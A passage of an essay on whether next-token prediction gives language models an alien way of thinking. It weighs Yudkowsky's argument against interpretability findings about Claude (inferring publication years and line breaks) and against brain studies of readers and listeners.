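Some of the findings about Claude fit this argument well, because the model carries out a computation that the writer didn't need. To predict the year of publication in a reference list, Claude adds the journal's volume number to its founding date, while the writer copies the year. To predict a line break, Claude has to infer the line limit from earlier lines and guess the length of a word it hasn't yet seen, because it can't simply break the line when it is full, as a person or a word processor does.

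The best reply is that, although the tasks differ, an impossibly hard task doesn't by itself give a learner with limited capacity an alien way of thinking. No model can predict all text perfectly, and Yudkowsky himself doesn't expect GPT models to factor large numbers. When the exact solution is out of reach, a model has to rely on whatever helps, and for ordinary prose that may be a representation of what the writer means, knows and wants. If predictive coding is right, the brain also learns by predicting a world that is much too complicated for it to predict exactly. This reply makes shared content likely, as the argument from similar tasks and data does, but it doesn't establish shared procedures.

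Yudkowsky's argument also compares the model with the person who wrote the text, while most people in the brain studies were reading or listening. Like the model, they had to make sense of words that someone else had chosen, so the distinction between predicting and producing text matters less when we compare models with brains. We expect the biggest differences where the model has to predict something that most readers ignore, such as how many characters fit on a line or in which year volume 36 of a journal appeared.
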